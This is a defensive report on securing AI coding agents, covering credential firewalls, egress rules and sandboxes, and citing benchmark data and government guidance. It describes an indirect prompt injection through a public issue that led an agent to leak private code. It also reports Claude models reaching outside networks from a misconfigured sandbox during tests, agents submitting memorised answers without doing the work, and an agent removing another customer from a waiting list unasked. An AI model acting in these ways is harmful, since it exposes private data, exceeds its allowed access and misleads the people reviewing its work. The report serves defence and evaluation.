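Cleaning the text more thoroughly can't replace the filter. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's input as a command. Programmers solved that problem by separating commands from data. An agent that answers issues is supposed to act on the requests in them, so its commands and data can't be cleanly separated.

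**Without a way to publish**, the agent can read the private file but can't show it to the attacker. It could, for instance, write its answer to a private staff channel. But it then can't reply automatically to the public or open pull requests in public repositories. For some tasks, a very narrow output is a good compromise. If the agent can only choose one of 16 labels for an issue, each run can reveal at most four bits, or half a typical character of text.

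Removing the comment tool is not enough to prevent publication, because an agent can also publish data to an allowed host, as happened in the Cowork leak.

### Blocking the flow instead of the ability

An agent could keep all three abilities across different runs if the system prevented private data from reaching a public destination within any one run. GitHub Next describes a method for this called decentralized information flow control. It attaches a set of secrecy tags to each agent and each item, where a tag names a private source. Two rules then apply:

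read allowed if tags(item) ⊆ tags(agent)

write allowed if tags(agent) ⊆ tags(destination)

In GitLost, the private repository was called testlocal. An agent with permission to read it would carry the tag {testlocal}, while a public issue has no tags. Since {testlocal} is not a subset of the empty set, the system would refuse the agent's comment on the issue. An agent without the tag could post the comment but could not have read the file. Neither result depends on what the issue says, so rephrasing the request wouldn't help the attacker.

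GitHub Next explains that the system recorded these flows without blocking them, and that the integrity filter alone "cannot prevent leaks across repos". Blocking them would also stop harmless replies. For example, an agent with permission to read the private code couldn't tell a user that the next release will fix a bug. Developers would want exemptions for such cases, and each exemption would allow the leak again for that workflow.

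### What remains of the case for the controls

GitLost shows that keeping credentials away from an agent, filtering its traffic and giving it a new machine are not enough to prevent a serious leak. The agent can publish private code even when all three controls work as designed.

Noma's workflow arguably lacked one of the three controls, since proper task isolation would have denied it the broad token. It didn't need to read the private repository to reply to the issue. But a support agent whose job is to answer strangers' questions from private code needs all three dangerous abilities for a single task, so giving each task its own credentials doesn't separate them.

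The leak does little to weaken the case for requiring the controls. If the token had been readable in the agent's container and the network open, the same issue could have led the agent to send the token to the attacker. The attacker could then have copied every repository the token covered until someone revoked it. With the controls in place, the attacker had to get each file through a public comment, and the gateway logged what the agent read.

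Microsoft (2026) describes a workflow in which Claude Code could read its own process's environment variables, including the workflow's Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed this by blocking access to the files involved. GitHub's design keeps the model key in a separate proxy, so the same mistake would not have exposed it.

A developer could read each of the support agent's replies before the system posts it, but would have to recognise private information in a helpful-looking answer, and Anthropic's paid testers caught few of the dangerous commands they were shown. Having the agent draft replies only from documents the company has already approved for publication would be safer, but the agent could then no longer look up the cause of a new bug in the code.

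## The Permission Denied experiment: what restrictions cost in finished work

Limits that contain a compromised session can also stop an ordinary one from finishing its task. *Permission Denied*, an August 2026 paper from the company Accomplish AI, measured how often this happens. Twelve coding agents completed an average of 73.7% of a set of command-line tasks without restrictions and 59.4% under the strictest restrictions. Most of the drop appeared when the agents lost administrator rights, before the researchers restricted the network.

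### Twelve agents, 89 tasks and three levels

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of technical command-line work such as compiling a program or repairing a git repository. An automated check decides whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic's four models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's three in Codex, xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in the Terminus-2 harness. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 trials, each in a new sandbox.

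The restrictions follow controls in a catalogue from NIST, the US standards institute. One is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the privileges it needs. The researchers call their strictest level "NIST-derived high" but do not claim it complies with the standard.

| | No restrictions | Non-root | Strictest | NIST control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network** | Open | Open | 205 allowed domains | Boundary protection |
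| **Files** | Writable | Writable as an ordinary user | Read-only outside the workspace and a few temporary folders | Access and information-flow control |
| **Privileges** | Administrator (root) | Ordinary user | Ordinary user with no way to gain privileges | Least privilege |

The operating system and a proxy enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. An agent that tried something forbidden got an ordinary error, such as a refused connection.

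The 205 allowed domains cover public package registries, code hosts, cloud platforms and the services that run the models. The researchers added none for particular tasks. The official solutions to 36 tasks used 30 outside domains, and only nine of these were on the list. But the network rules alone made only one task impossible, because an agent could usually get equivalent material from an allowed host. For example, if the main R package archive was blocked, the agent could get the same packages from another registry.

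This flexibility weakens security. The list allows every address under amazonaws.com, and the researchers' own solution to one task used that entry to download model files that were blocked at their usual source. A compromised session could use the same entry to upload data to a stranger's storage bucket, much as files left Cowork through an approved host. The study measured how much the restrictions reduced finished work, not how well they protect, and a list strict enough to prevent such uploads would probably leave more work unfinished.

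### Testing the boundary before each trial

Before an agent started, test programs attempted forbidden actions to confirm that its sandbox blocked them. They also tried to get around the limits, for instance by connecting to a numeric address instead of a host name or by starting a second process. They then confirmed that permitted actions still worked, because a sandbox that blocked everything would have passed the other tests.

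If a required check failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a new sandbox. The agent had not yet run, so the failure could not be its fault. Running it anyway would not have shown whether it could work under the restrictions, because it might have succeeded through a hole in the network rules or failed only because it couldn't write to its own workspace.

Outside an experiment, an untested boundary can lead to real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later put the total at four incidents.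 It said that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The models in those tests had instructions to attack a fictional target and ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary coding agent is much less likely to do the same. But anyone who runs a sandbox could make the configuration mistake.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision, and to confirm that each task can be solved. The last step is also a safety measure, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways to do it. In one of the incidents, Claude couldn't reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others.

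### How much work the agents lost

All twelve agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest level. The table shows the percentage of trials that succeeded and the change in average cost.

| Model | No restrictions | Non-root | Strictest | Points lost at strictest | Change in cost at strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 7.1 | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 9.7 | +29% |
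| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 11.2 | +19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 11.6 | +33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 12.3 | +35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 15.4 | +36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 15.7 | +23% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 16.5 | +34% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 17.6 | +31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 17.6 | +47% |
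| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 18.0 | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 18.3 | +21% |

Grok 4.5 kept more of its success than any other model, but its cost for the full set of tasks rose from about $46 to $123. Small differences between models mean little, because each agent had only three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5's results also partly reflect Opus 4.8, which answered 29.9% of Fable 5's requests after a safety classifier intervened.

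Removing administrator rights lowered the average score by about 12 points, and adding the network, file and remaining privilege limits lowered it by another two. Four agents did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one, probably by chance. The small second drop doesn't prove that network and file limits have little effect by themselves. Many tasks that need administrator rights also write to protected folders, so the file limits might have caused much of the same loss if the researchers had added them first.

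The choice of harness can matter more than the restrictions. Moving GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build cut its success rate without restrictions from 71.9% to 34.5%, a drop about twice the largest loss in the table.

About half of the average loss comes from seven tasks that the strictest rules make impossible. Six require the agent to write to a protected folder, and the seventh needs a file from a blocked site. The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks can be solved within the rules, but average success on them still fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

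Some of the remaining loss came from the benchmark's checks. One task asked agents to build the SQLite database program and make it available as a command. At the strictest level, all 36 attempts failed because the check didn't search the folder where the agents had to build it. With the check corrected, 29 attempts passed, compared with 35 of 36 without restrictions. The table uses the original checks, so it slightly overstates the losses.

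The rest was concentrated in tasks whose official solution broke under the rules:

| | Success without restrictions | Success at strictest level | Cost at strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 tasks whose official solution still worked** | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| **32 tasks that needed a different solution** | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The two-point drop in the first row could be due to chance. A company could therefore estimate much of the loss in finished work before using an agent, by running its existing build and test scripts inside the proposed sandbox. If the scripts work unchanged, the restrictions will probably reduce finished work only slightly.

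### What agents did when blocked

At the strictest level, 2,051 trials had complete enough records to count blocked actions, and a third of them (675) contained at least one. Network refusals were the most common type. They occurred in 500 trials, with an average of 10.5 per affected trial and a high of 171. About 62% of network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a destination that had already been blocked.

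These repeats don't show that agents were deliberately testing the boundary. Package installers retry failed downloads automatically, and those retries look the same in the records as ones an agent chose to make. The agents also had no stated rule to break. The researchers found no repeat attempts after errors that look final, such as a failed write to a read-only folder.

Agents rarely gave up. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. About 59% of the additional failures were timeouts, and 37% were wrong solutions.

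The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Luna 100 attempts at each of two tasks, with and without restrictions. With restrictions, the success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other, while the typical cost roughly tripled on both. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code when the agent couldn't install them normally.

An agent that works around a restriction can leave part of its work unusable. In a statistics task, agents under restrictions had to install an R package and use it to compute estimates. Almost all got the estimates right, but none passed, because each had installed the package where only its own script could find it. Without restrictions, 88.9% of attempts passed.

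In the task that needed the blocked file, 13 trials still passed by submitting the exact expected number. The researchers describe one in which the agent had neither downloaded the data nor done the calculation, and may have memorised the answer during training. For a company, an invented result that passes the tests would be worse than an open failure, so whoever reviews the agent's work should be able to see that a download was blocked.

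The refusals also complicate monitoring. No attacker was involved in these trials, yet the agent hit the boundary in a third of them. A security team that treated every blocked connection as a sign of a compromised session would face many false alarms. An unusual destination is probably a better warning than a refusal alone.

### From the benchmark to a company's codebase

The Permission Denied experiment directly tested egress control, which is part of what the three controls require, but it didn't test a credential firewall or compare outbound-only connections with the alternatives. Every trial, including those without restrictions, ran in a new sandbox, so the results don't show how task isolation affects the amount of work agents finish.

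A company could lose less finished work than these figures suggest. Many benchmark tasks assume that the agent can install software as an administrator, but a company can prepare a template with the necessary tools installed. It can also give agents more time and tell them in advance which hosts and folders they may use, which might prevent many of the retries and timeouts. The researchers tested none of these changes.

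The restrictions could block more work at a company that uses private registries and databases. The strictest level blocked private network addresses, so an agent couldn't have reached an internal database. It also couldn't have replaced an internal package with a copy from a public registry, as agents did in the benchmark. The company would have to allow each internal service explicitly, and database drivers that ignore the proxy would still fail.

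Internal services usually need a login as well. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, Claude Code's cloud sessions don't support single sign-on through a browser and have no dedicated store for secrets. GitHub logins go through a proxy, but a team that needs another credential has to either put it in an environment variable, which weakens the credential firewall, or leave the task undone.

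Other work needs almost no outside access. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes Codex agents working on SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The researchers left the network open so that agents could install packages, but turned off Codex's web search tools and told the agents not to use the internet. No agent tried to install anything, so blocking the network completely would not have affected their work.

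Newer models may also lose fewer points under restrictions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists an unrestricted score of 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra, higher than any agent in the study, and the two agents in the study with the highest unrestricted scores lost the fewest points under the strictest level. But GPT-5.6 Terra, not far behind those two in unrestricted score, lost more than twice as many points as Grok 4.5, so a high unrestricted score doesn't guarantee a small loss under restrictions.

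### When separation saves time

Separating an agent's parts can also make it faster. Anthropic moved the harness of Managed Agents out of the container, which also kept credentials away from Claude's code. After the move, the median wait for the first response fell by about 60%, and the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

In the old design, Claude couldn't start until the container was ready. Every session had to clone the repository and start its processes first, even if it never ran a command. In the new design, the harness calls the model immediately and creates a container only when Claude needs one.

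The improvement therefore came from not waiting for a container rather than from the security boundary itself. An agent that fixes bugs needs the repository almost at once, so much of the wait may move from before the first response to just after it. Anthropic doesn't report whether whole tasks finished sooner. A developer whose harness already runs on a laptop has no such wait, and adding a sandbox there could make the start slightly slower.

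## Guidance and defaults: how far the controls have become a baseline

Lost work is one reason a company might leave the three controls out. Whether it has to justify that choice depends on how far they have become a baseline. They could become one if experts agreed on recommending them, if coding agents enabled them by default, or if customers, insurers and regulators required them. By December 2026, published advice covered most of what the controls do, but many coding agents left the protection to the user, and the main government guidance was not binding.

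### How strongly experts recommend each control

NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, divides its advice into mandatory and recommended controls. The mandatory controls block network access to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project folder, and writes to any agent configuration file. The team only recommends keeping secrets from the agent and limiting how long a sandbox lasts. It adds that companies should adapt the list to their own work and tolerance for risk, so even the mandatory controls are only strong advice.

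Data theft is one reason to put egress control first, and reverse shells are another. In a reverse shell, malware in the sandbox opens a connection to an attacker, who sends commands back over it. An outbound-only worker receives its commands the same way, so the outbound-only rule can't stop a reverse shell, but blocking unknown hosts can.

NVIDIA concedes that exposed secrets remain a risk even with network controls. The Nx attack is a good argument for making credential protection mandatory too, because the stolen tokens left through GitHub, which is on many allowlists.

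The *Agentic System Credential Protection Framework* from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, consists mostly of direct instructions, such as "build", "prevent" and "implement", and rarely uses "should" or "consider". It tells firms to build agent environments that contain no credentials, prevent agents from reading environment variables that might hold secrets, and use a broker that issues temporary credentials for specific tasks. It also calls for storing the most sensitive credentials with no network connection to the agents. FINOS lists the drawbacks too: more complexity, slower agents, higher costs, and older systems that are hard to adapt.

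Hartman, an instructor at the security training company SANS, wants a broker to handle every credential an agent uses. Companies that aren't ready for this can start by listing the credentials their agents hold and replacing long-lived ones with short-lived tokens. They can also plant fake credentials that raise an alarm when anyone tries to use them, which doesn't prevent theft but can quickly reveal a compromised session. Hartman's article promotes his draft standard and several SANS courses, so it is weaker evidence of expert agreement than a standard from SANS would be.

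| | Credentials | Network | Separation of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NVIDIA's red team** | Recommended: keep secrets from the agent | Mandatory: block unknown sites | Recommended: new or regularly rebuilt sandboxes |
| **FINOS** | Instruction: no credentials in the agent's environment | Instruction: keep agents away from credential stores; no general list of allowed hosts | Instruction: credentials that expire with the task |
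| **Hartman** | Proposal: a broker for every credential | Not covered | Proposal: a new credential for each action |

None of the three recommends outbound-only connections by name, perhaps because that rule matters mainly when a vendor's harness controls a customer's machine.

### Government guidance

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In its announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that organisations "should" limit agents to low-risk tasks and that deployments "need to enforce strict privilege controls". Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies also advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access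 to sensitive data or critical systems.

This advice supports narrow credentials, but a company could follow it and still leave a narrow token where the agent can read it. The Australian agency's later advice on using agents for cyber defence comes closer to task isolation. It includes isolating agents and strictly controlling how systems and environments interact, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

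NIST, NSA and CISA followed in October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the US federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI model tests. The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices, including technical controls, protected monitoring systems, and a check on containment before an agent resumes work after an incident.

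The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, although NIST, NSA and CISA say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They fit only some incidents involving coding agents, because the agencies define a control incident as one in which the agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify, but GitLost would not, because an outsider used a message to tell the agent what to fetch.

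Standards for agents' credentials are at an earlier stage. Hartman reports that NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 about which existing identity standards might suit agents. NIST then began a blog series on the subject with *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August, followed by *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had received more than 20 individual proposals on agents' identity and authorization by the time Hartman wrote.

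### Who could insist on the controls

A general rule could require some of this protection without mentioning coding agents. FINOS says that protecting agents' credentials supports existing regulatory requirements in financial services, so a bank might need something like a credential firewall to satisfy its regulator. Insurers' questionnaires and customers' contracts are often private, so it is hard to know how many insurers and customers ask for the controls.

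Employers can already enforce some of these controls. OpenAI's Codex accepts settings from a company's device management system that limit what individual users and projects can change, and Claude Code lets administrators lock the list of allowed hosts. Employers' rules will probably affect many developers sooner than laws will.

### What coding agents do by default

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven agents, mostly in versions from July 2026. One of them, OpenClaw, is a general assistant that passes coding work to other agents.

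| Isolation in the source code | Agents |
|---|---|
| **Built-in operating-system sandbox** | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| **Support for Docker or other separate environments** | OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent, Hermes |
| **Sandbox that the user has to switch on** | Claude Code |
| **No sandbox** | Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi |

The table shows what each agent's code contains, which isn't always what runs by default. Hermes, for example, supports six kinds of environment, including the user's own machine, where it relies on rules about commands instead of isolation. Barbaste and colleagues list Docker support for mini-SWE-agent in one place and call the agent unsandboxed in another. Mistral Vibe can put its work in a separate Git worktree, but this provides no security.

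Project size doesn't explain which agents have a sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode are about as large as some agents that have one, but their developers worked on other protections instead. OpenCode, the dedicated coding agent with the most stars on GitHub, analyses each shell command and by default allows almost everything inside the project folder. It asks before reaching outside that folder or reading files that commonly hold secrets.

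Codex provides the most protection of the agents that run locally. On Linux, its sandbox makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders and can block commands from accessing the network. Codex also includes a credential firewall, though Barbaste and colleagues don't say whether it is on by default.

They warn that feature lists go out of date within weeks, and their evidence on Claude Code, from a copy of the source code that had circulated in March, was already old. But the main finding still held in December 2026, when Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* listed the sandbox as off by default. On Windows, Claude Code can sandbox commands only if the user runs it inside Windows' Linux environment.

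Once a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, the list of allowed network hosts starts empty. By default, however, commands can still read credential files and inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables.

Google has since made its agent harder to check. It ended consumer access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026, though business customers kept theirs. The successor, Antigravity CLI, is closed source, so nobody outside Google can verify its isolation by reading the code.

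Agents whose harness runs in a vendor's cloud generally have more controls on by default, such as a separate sandbox for each task or outbound-only connections.

### Sandboxes that users can add

Developers can also put an agent inside a separate sandbox product. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), written for the security company Kudelski, compares four of these: nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell.

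Docker Sandboxes and microsandbox run agents in microVMs. nono and OpenShell use Linux kernel security features to limit what an agent's processes can do. OpenShell's kernel-level limits alone don't meet the recommendation of NVIDIA's own red team, which prefers virtual machines.

Three of the four offer some form of credential firewall. Docker uses a proxy, and microsandbox replaces placeholders with real credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), nono gives a tool a "phantom key" and limits each tool call's authority separately.

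Network defaults vary more. OpenShell blocks every outbound connection that the user hasn't declared, according to NVIDIA. Its rules can be specific enough to let the program curl read from GitHub's API but not write to it, as an example in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026) shows. OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox but lets administrators change the network rules while an agent is running, which makes it easier to add a missing host without stopping work. microsandbox allows connections to the public internet, subject to a policy for each task.

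These products can add isolation to agents that lack it. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, released three prototypes that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. Less common agents can take more work to support. Docker has no ready-made template for the Command Code agent, so Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, wrote one from scratch to run the agent in a microVM and keep its API key outside.

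### Cost and friction

One argument for requiring the controls is that they take little effort to add. Willison's simplest demonstration needs two commands, as does the basic OpenShell setup. Building a sandbox into a coding agent is harder, and Barbaste and colleagues found that it takes thousands of lines of code. But an agent's developers do this work once for all its users, and Gemini CLI's developers reduced it by using programs the operating system already provides.

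Opponents can answer that the harder part comes after installation, when a build fails or an agent can't finish its work, as happened often in the Permission Denied experiment. In fingon.iki.fi's *Custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, a developer complains that the agents' built-in sandbox rules "break often" and are painful to configure for each tool. One problem arose with the Go programming language because the developer keeps its downloaded packages and build files in an unusual place. A requirement achieves little if people respond to such problems by switching the sandbox off.

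This developer still uses sandboxing, though, and now uses nono for every agent. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the friction comes from configuring a different sandbox for each agent. Sandboxes also remove some friction because agents inside them need to ask for permission less often.

A company can stop employees from turning off a sandbox, but it then has to make sure ordinary builds work inside it. Otherwise, some employees will probably move their work to tools the company doesn't control.

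### Low-risk work and harm to other people

A uniform requirement would also cover work that hardly needs protection. Barbaste and colleagues recommend approval modes for tools used by fairly trusted developers, and an operating-system sandbox for enterprise, shared or automated use. They consider the minimal protection in Aider and mini-SWE-agent defensible for trusted users. Someone who runs an agent on a spare computer with no credentials would gain little from a credential firewall.

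The weakness in this argument is that an agent can do damage even during a harmless task, as the PocketOS deletion showed. Risk depends on what the machine can reach, which is harder for a developer to judge than the difficulty of the task. A baseline control also allows exceptions, which the owner of the spare computer could easily justify but a developer with cloud keys in the home directory could not.

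A wrong judgement may harm other people. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user had asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, the agent couldn't undo it, and the other customer had no say in how much access the agent received.

A developer might refuse a control that is worth having overall. For example, suppose an unprotected agent has a 1% chance each year of a serious failure, which would cost the developer $5,000 and other people $200,000. The controls cost $500 a year in lost time.

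developer's expected loss = 1% × $5,000 = $50

everyone's expected loss = 1% × $205,000 = $2,050

A developer who counts only their own losses won't spend $500 to avoid a loss of $50. The controls are worth up to $2,050 when other people's losses are included, which is the economic case for requiring them.

The result depends on how well the controls work. If they prevented only a fifth of the damage, they would save $410, which is less than they cost. In the waiting-list case, for example, the agent wasn't writing code and may have used only access that its user had given it. If so, neither a credential firewall nor an egress rule that allowed the booking service would have protected the other customer. The case supports narrower permissions more than it supports these controls.

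### False confidence

Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox. They argue that a partial one inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and they let users add isolation through extensions. The word "sandbox" is indeed easy to misunderstand. Barbaste and colleagues found that in OpenCode's code it means a Git worktree. If a company required only "a sandbox", a supplier could meet the requirement with something that doesn't stop an attacker.

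TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5*, from September 2026, tested four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, and none blocked every attack. The sandboxes were Claude Code's built-in one, nono and two of TNG's own, and the target was a made-up project containing a file of API keys. Pillar Security, which analysed 14 sandbox products, describes microVMs as the strongest isolation but notes that some limit session length.

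TNG Technology Consulting also found that every sandbox was better than none, which is a reason not to leave one out, as Pi's developers did. Leaving out a partial sandbox avoids misleading users, but gives them no protection unless they add their own. Requiring specific results is a better way to prevent false confidence. For example, a company could check that code in the sandbox can't read a planted key or upload a file to a stranger's account.

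### Advice from companies that sell the controls

Much of the advice comes from organisations with something to promote. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) recommends the company's own OpenShell. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) opens a series that describes security failures and explains how Docker Sandboxes would help. TNG included its own products in its test, and Hartman recommends a broker based on Hartman's own draft.

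A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim wrong. TNG Technology Consulting reported that its own sandboxes also let attacks through, and NVIDIA's red team recommends stronger isolation than OpenShell's kernel-level limits provide. Government agencies, which don't sell sandboxes, also want strict limits on what agents can access, but their advice is less specific, so it supports the general aim more than it supports any vendor's design.

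### Network rules are ahead, and credential protection is behind

Egress control is the furthest along toward becoming a baseline. Of the recommended protections compared above, it is the only one NVIDIA's red team calls mandatory. OpenShell blocks undeclared connections by default, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with no allowed hosts. The main weakness is that users often have to install or turn on the sandbox first. Outbound-only connections are already standard for workers because vendors build them in.

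Progress on task isolation depends on where the agent runs. Hosted services commonly create a new environment for each task. A local sandbox such as Claude Code's limits what each command can do, but commands still run in the developer's existing project folder, so one task can leave files for the next.

Credential firewalls are the least common of these controls in the defaults, although FINOS and Hartman make credentials their main concern. A developer could switch on Claude Code's sandbox, follow every item on NVIDIA's mandatory list, and still leave SSH and cloud keys where the agent's commands can read them.
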